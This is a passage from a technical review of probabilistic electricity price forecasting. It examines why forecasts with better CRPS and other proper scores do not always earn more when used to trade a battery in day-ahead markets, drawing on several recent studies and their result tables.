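Hirsch and Ziel show that profit from this strategy is not a proper test of a forecast. Expected profit is the chance that both orders succeed times the average profit when they do. An overdispersed forecast has wider intervals, so the trader offers to buy at a higher price and sell at a lower one. Both orders then succeed more often, but the average profit when they do is lower. If the higher success rate outweighs the lower profit per trade, the trader earns more with the wrong forecast than with the true distribution.

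In one of their simulations, prices are normal with means of 50 and 100 and a standard deviation of 10, as in the example above. At the 50% level, a forecaster who reports a standard deviation of s sets limits that are k = 0.0674s true standard deviations from the means. If the two prices are independent, and energy losses and costs are left out, then:

- Chance that the trade goes ahead: Φ(k)²
- Average gain when it does: 50 + 20φ(k)/Φ(k)

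| Forecast standard deviation | Buying and selling limits | Chance of a trade | Average gain per trade (EUR) | Expected gain per day (EUR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.4 and 96.6 | 40% | 61.9 | 24.7 |
| 10 (correct) | 56.7 and 93.3 | 56% | 58.5 | 32.9 |
| 20 | 63.5 and 86.5 | 83% | 53.5 | 44.5 |
| No limits | None | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The forecaster who doubles the standard deviation earns 35% more than the one who reports the truth, despite having a 16% worse expected CRPS. The limits are almost entirely harmful here because the evening price is below the midday price on only about one day in 5,000, so nearly every trade they prevent would have made money. They even block a purchase at 60 followed by a sale at 130. Hirsch and Ziel point out that the real linked order on EPEX SPOT depends on the pair's total cash flow, so it would not have this fault.

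In other markets, the same strategy can reward overconfidence instead of underconfidence. Hirsch and Ziel found that if the gap between the two prices is small and prices are volatile, wider limits allow unprofitable trades. With means of 90 and 100, a standard deviation of 20 and the 90% level, a correct forecaster earns 12.9 EUR a day on average. A forecaster who doubles the standard deviation earns 10.1, and one who halves it earns 15.4.

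Part of the problem is that levels aren't comparable across forecasters. In the table, the forecaster with a standard deviation of 20 places the same orders at the 50% level as the correct forecaster would at the 82% level. Comparing forecasters at a fixed level therefore tests their attitudes to risk as well as their knowledge. It would be fairer to let each forecaster use the level that earned them the most on earlier data.

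The strategy also does not account for the correlation between prices. A strong positive correlation makes trading less risky because the battery's gain varies less, as in the earlier two-hour example, but it also makes the paired order less likely to succeed. The purchase fails on days when both prices are high, and the sale fails on days when both are low. At the 50% level, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 cuts the chance of a trade from 56% to about 50%.

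### Trading on whole-day paths

Hirsch and Ziel's alternative accounts for the dependence between hours by starting from simulated paths of the day's 24 prices. For each path, the trader calculates the profit from every pair of hours, which gives a distribution of profit for each pair. The trader then picks the pair with the best distribution, judged by its average or a risk measure, and submits orders without price limits.

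For a trader who cares only about average profit, this is a proper test. Someone who knows the true distribution picks the trade with the highest expected profit, so no other forecast can earn more on average. But the test isn't strictly proper, because many wrong forecasts lead to the same trade. Suppose the cheapest hour has a true mean price of 40 EUR/MWh and the most expensive later hour has a mean of 110. If there are no operating costs, a forecaster who predicts 0 and 1 for those two hours, and 0.5 for every other hour, makes the same trade as someone who knows the true distribution.

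*When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026), a study of battery storage, notes that two forecasts have the same value if they lead the operator to charge and discharge at the same times. It therefore measures forecasts by Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predicted prices with the order of the actual ones. For 24 hours there are 276 pairs, and the correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A forecast that is 50 EUR/MWh too high in every hour has a very high MAE but a perfect rank correlation. However, the operator cannot tell from the order of the hours whether the price gap between them will cover the cost of trading.

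In a 2025 study of point forecasts, Maciejowska and colleagues also assess properties other than accuracy, such as the association between predicted and actual prices. One of their measures adds up how many hours off the forecast was in timing the day's cheapest and most expensive hours. In Hirsch and Ziel's German tests, the total was 5.3 hours for their distributional regression, 6.3 for LEAR with past errors and 11.1 for climatology.

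A forecast that does well for one battery can fail for another. A battery that takes one hour to charge needs only one cheap hour to charge and one expensive hour to discharge, but a four-hour battery needs four of each, so errors in the middle of the price ranking can also reduce its profit. Hirsch and Ziel construct forecasts that are perfect for the one-hour battery and far from optimal for the two-hour and four-hour ones.

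### A profitable model that misjudged its risk

Total profit isn't a proper test of forecasts for a cautious trader. Suppose the trader judges each trade by its average profit in the worst 10% of cases, called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and trades only if that figure is positive. If a trade has an expected profit of 10 EUR with a standard deviation of 20, its CVaR is about −25 EUR, so a trader with the correct forecast stays out. If a forecaster wrongly gives the standard deviation as 5, the CVaR appears to be about +1 EUR and the trader goes ahead. Staying out is the right decision under the trader's rule, but over a year of such days the wrong forecast earns 3,650 EUR on average and the correct one earns nothing.

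Something similar seems to have happened in Hirsch and Ziel's case study, which applied their seven models to a 10 MWh battery in Germany. When the trader maximised expected profit, the distributional regressions, which also had the best scores, earned the most. When the trader maximised CVaR at the 75% or 90% level (the average of the worst 25% or 10% of outcomes), LEAR with past errors earned the most.

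Each model also stated a profit that it expected the day's trades to fall short of on 25% or 10% of days. The table shows how often they did so for a one-hour battery with one cycle a day. I have added the target to the differences that Hirsch and Ziel report. (They give positive differences for too many shortfalls, although the caption of their table says the opposite.)

| Model | Target 25% | Target 10% |
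|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 14% | 7% |
| Naive | 57% | 43% |
| LEAR with past errors | 43% | 32% |
| Regression, independent hours | 39% | 24% |
| Regression, one set of correlations | 37% | 19% |

On almost one day in three, the most profitable model did worse than a result it had forecast to fall below only one day in ten. It probably earned more because it underestimated the risk and so took trades that looked too risky under the regressions' forecasts, in a period when most such trades made money. A trader who had set aside cash based on its forecasts would have run short three times as often as planned. The regressions also understated the risk, but by less, and adding correlations between hours reduced the error.

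The Sharpe ratio, which is the average daily profit divided by the standard deviation of daily profits, doesn't solve the problem. Climatology had surprisingly high Sharpe ratios because its wide distributions led to very cautious trading, with small, steady profits.

Hirsch and Ziel therefore tried to judge the decisions themselves. They took the trades chosen by one model and had every model forecast the profit from them. Scoring each model on its own trades would have been unfair, because the models chose different trades and some are easier to predict than others. If another model's forecast was significantly better, the original model's basis for the trade was doubtful. The regressions forecast profit best, whichever model had chosen the trades. Climatology, which has by far the worst CRPS, did surprisingly well at forecasting the risk of LEAR's trades. The method covers only the hours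 in which a model trades, so it gives no credit for staying out of a bad trade.

The design of the battery experiment also affected the results. Many studies allow one purchase and one sale a day. When Hirsch and Ziel let the cautious trader spread orders over many hours, profits rose, especially for climatology and for the regression that treats hours as independent. Limiting the trader to one purchase and one sale had exaggerated the value of modelling dependence between hours.

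### TabPFN and the DDNN

Lipiecki and Weron's study has the most extensive comparison of scores and profits. The TabPFN models had the best CRPS in all three countries, but they did not always earn the most. These are some of the German results, with total profits in EUR for 2021 to 2025:

| Model | CRPS | No limits | 90% level | 70% level | 50% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | 131,919 | 121,026 | 99,013 | 80,768 |
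| TabPFN-TS-3 | 9.33 | 132,716 | 125,903 | 105,989 | 85,416 |
| DDNN | 10.70 | 130,434 | 122,825 | 104,520 | 86,123 |
| LEAR with conformal prediction | 12.23 | 128,843 | 115,036 | 92,585 | 74,324 |
| Moirai-2 | 16.20 | 121,823 | 115,909 | 95,257 | 72,350 |

The DDNN earned 6.6% more than TabPFN-3 at the 50% level, although its CRPS was 17% higher. It earned the most in all three countries at the 60% and 50% levels, and also in Spain at the 80% and 70% levels. At the 50% level, it earned under 1% more than the best TabPFN model in Germany but 11% more in Spain.

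Profits and scores agreed much better without price limits. The 11 models in the German test form 55 pairs, and in 52 of them the model with the lower CRPS earned more. At the 50% level, this was true of only 40 pairs. The results without limits were similar in Poland and Spain. Better-scored forecasts therefore earned more when the trader used them only to pick the hours, and much of the conflict appeared only when the trader also used them to set limits.

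The DDNN's success under the cautious strategies may partly reflect the bias that Hirsch and Ziel describe. If two forecasters are calibrated, prices should stay within their limits about equally often, however sharp the forecasts are. But at the 80% level in Germany, the DDNN completed 1,346 trades in 1,826 days, more than TabPFN-3, so its intervals may have been wider relative to its errors. Lipiecki and Weron do not report coverage, however, and differences in the predicted hours or in how errors move together could also explain the extra trades.

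The cautious strategies earned less than trading without limits for every model in every country. Trading at the 50% level cut TabPFN-3's German profit by 39%. The limits prevented some large losses and generally raised the average profit per completed trade, but only a very risk-averse trader would accept the lower total profit.

Large differences in accuracy had little effect on profit. Moirai-2's CRPS was 77% higher than TabPFN-3's, yet with no limits it earned only 8% less. A forecaster can pick out a cheap midday hour and an expensive evening one without knowing prices precisely. TabPFN-3 earned 1,485 EUR more than the DDNN over five years, or about 300 EUR a year for each megawatt-hour of storage. Perfect knowledge of prices would have earned the battery 143,474 EUR, and the best model came within 8% of that.

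### Forecasting the profit itself

A trader who owns a battery could score profit forecasts instead of price forecasts. Weron and Maciejowska tried both on German and Spanish data for 2022 to 2024. Their trader picks the pair of hours with the highest median profit and trades only if the forecast probability of a loss is below a threshold. The table shows German results as a share of the profit possible with perfect foresight. The CRPS for profit is an average over all 276 possible pairs of hours. The last three probabilistic methods average forecasts from several estimation windows.

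| Method | CRPS, prices | CRPS, profit | Share of maximum, no costs | Share of maximum, cost of 40 EUR/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast only | – | – | 90.4% | 83.0% |
| In-sample errors | 18.67 | 15.67 | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Historical simulation | 16.74 | 15.49 | 88.4% | 81.4% |
| Quantile regression | 16.23 | 16.08 | 88.6% | 81.0% |
| Multiple split | 16.42 | 14.32 | 90.9% | 85.5% |

Quantile regression has the best CRPS for prices but the worst for profit, and it earns less than the simple point forecast. It produces a separate distribution for each hour, so Weron and Maciejowska had to treat the hours as independent. This assumption exaggerates the uncertainty about the difference between two hours' prices, and the 95% intervals for profit covered 97.3% of outcomes. Multiple split adds the errors of whole past days to the forecast, which preserves the dependence between hours.

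Weron and Maciejowska conclude that the most profitable methods also forecast profit best. This is true of multiple split, but in-sample errors earn more than historical simulation despite having a worse CRPS for profit and the worst CRPS for prices in the table. Better point forecasts may be the reason. The in-sample method fits its regression to 364 days, whereas historical simulation and quantile regression reserve half the year to collect errors or fit the quantiles, which leaves at most 182 days for the regression. A better regression would help the trader choose the right hours, even if the forecast distribution around it was too narrow.

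The value of knowing the distribution depends on costs. Without costs, a trade makes money almost every day, so knowing when to stay out adds little. With a cost of 40 EUR/MWh, even a trader with perfect foresight would have traded on only 80% of days in Germany and 57% in Spain. At that cost, Multiple split earned 3% more than the point forecast in Germany and 9% more in Spain. It also reduced the risk. On the worst 5% of trading days in Germany, it lost at least 13.8 EUR, compared with at least 21.8 EUR for the point forecast.

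These gains are somewhat overstated because Weron and Maciejowska report each probabilistic method's results at the threshold that was most profitable over the test period. A real trader would have had to choose the threshold beforehand. The ranking of the probabilistic methods is less affected, since multiple split and its averaged version earned the most in Germany at every threshold except the strictest.

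### Choosing forecasters by their scores

Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, tested whether traders profit from combining or selecting forecasters by score, using the 554 days of German prices from the original DDNN study. They averaged several models' quantiles, either with equal weights or with CRPS learning, which updates the weights separately for each quantile to minimise the CRPS. CRPS learning was slightly more accurate on average, and the best ensemble that used it was significantly better than all its competitors.

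Nitka and Weron conclude that the higher accuracy of CRPS learning was not worth the extra computation, because equal weights mostly earned more. But in their table, which compares six pairs of ensembles at five levels from 50% to 90%, CRPS learning earned more in 16 of the 30 comparisons. Equal weights earned more in all six comparisons at the 50% level and in five of the six at 60%. The two methods split the comparisons evenly at 70%, and CRPS learning earned more in every comparison at 80% and 90%.

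In this version of the strategy, the trader also checks the profit in the worst case that the limits allow and stays out if it is negative. A higher level therefore makes the trader more cautious, which lowered profits at 90%. The highest profit in the study, 12,225 EUR, came from an equally weighted ensemble at the 60% level. The best result with CRPS learning was 12,138 EUR, less than 1% lower, so the two methods were practically equal for a trader free to choose the level.

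Serafin and Uniejewski had the trader switch between nine forecasts on German data from 2015 to 2023, each day using the one that had done best over the previous 30 days by a chosen measure. Choosing by pinball loss over all hours and quantiles worked fairly well. But at almost every level, the trader earned the most per megawatt-hour when choosing by how often both of a forecast's limit orders would have succeeded.

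That result needs careful interpretation, partly because Serafin and Uniejewski don't say whether the forecaster with the best coverage is the one with the highest coverage or the one closest to the nominal level. If it is the highest, the rule favours forecasters with wide intervals. Wide intervals could raise profits in this strategy, where the orders are separate and a half-completed trade leads to a forced one the next day, even if these forecasts contain no more information about prices. The study also reports profit per megawatt-hour rather than total profit and does not test the differences for significance.

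Point forecasts show a similar pattern. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (Serafin and Nitka, 2025) tests a method for selecting which past days to fit a model to. The method had the lowest RMSE in nearly every year and market, but it did not earn the most. In Germany, improvements in RMSE had no apparent correlation with improvements in profit per trade. The correlation was more visible in Spain and New England, where only the methods with the best RMSE beat the benchmark's economic results. Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron also found that the methods with the best statistical scores did not necessarily make the most money in the intraday market.

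### Comparing profits fairly

The 2024 Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition, which covered wind and solar output rather than prices, ranked entrants on both pinball loss and revenue. The two rankings can differ because a producer's revenue also depends on predicting the gap between the day-ahead and imbalance prices.

Hirsch and Ziel recommend a similar combination of proper scores, checks on decision quality, and profit for prices. If the same model does best on all three, the case for it is strong. If the results differ, the checks may show why. A model that earns more because it doesn't account for risk will have too many shortfalls, and one that earns more because its limits are loose will complete more trades than its intervals imply.

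Profit comparisons need significance tests as much as score comparisons do. Lipiecki and Weron tested differences in accuracy but not in profit, and they warn against reading much into small gaps. TabPFN-3's lead over the DDNN in Germany with no limits was 0.81 EUR a day. Over 1,826 independent days, that lead would be significant only if the daily difference between the two models' profits had a standard deviation below about 18 EUR. The DDNN's lead at the 50% level was 2.93 EUR a day, which would be significant with a standard deviation of up to about 64 EUR.
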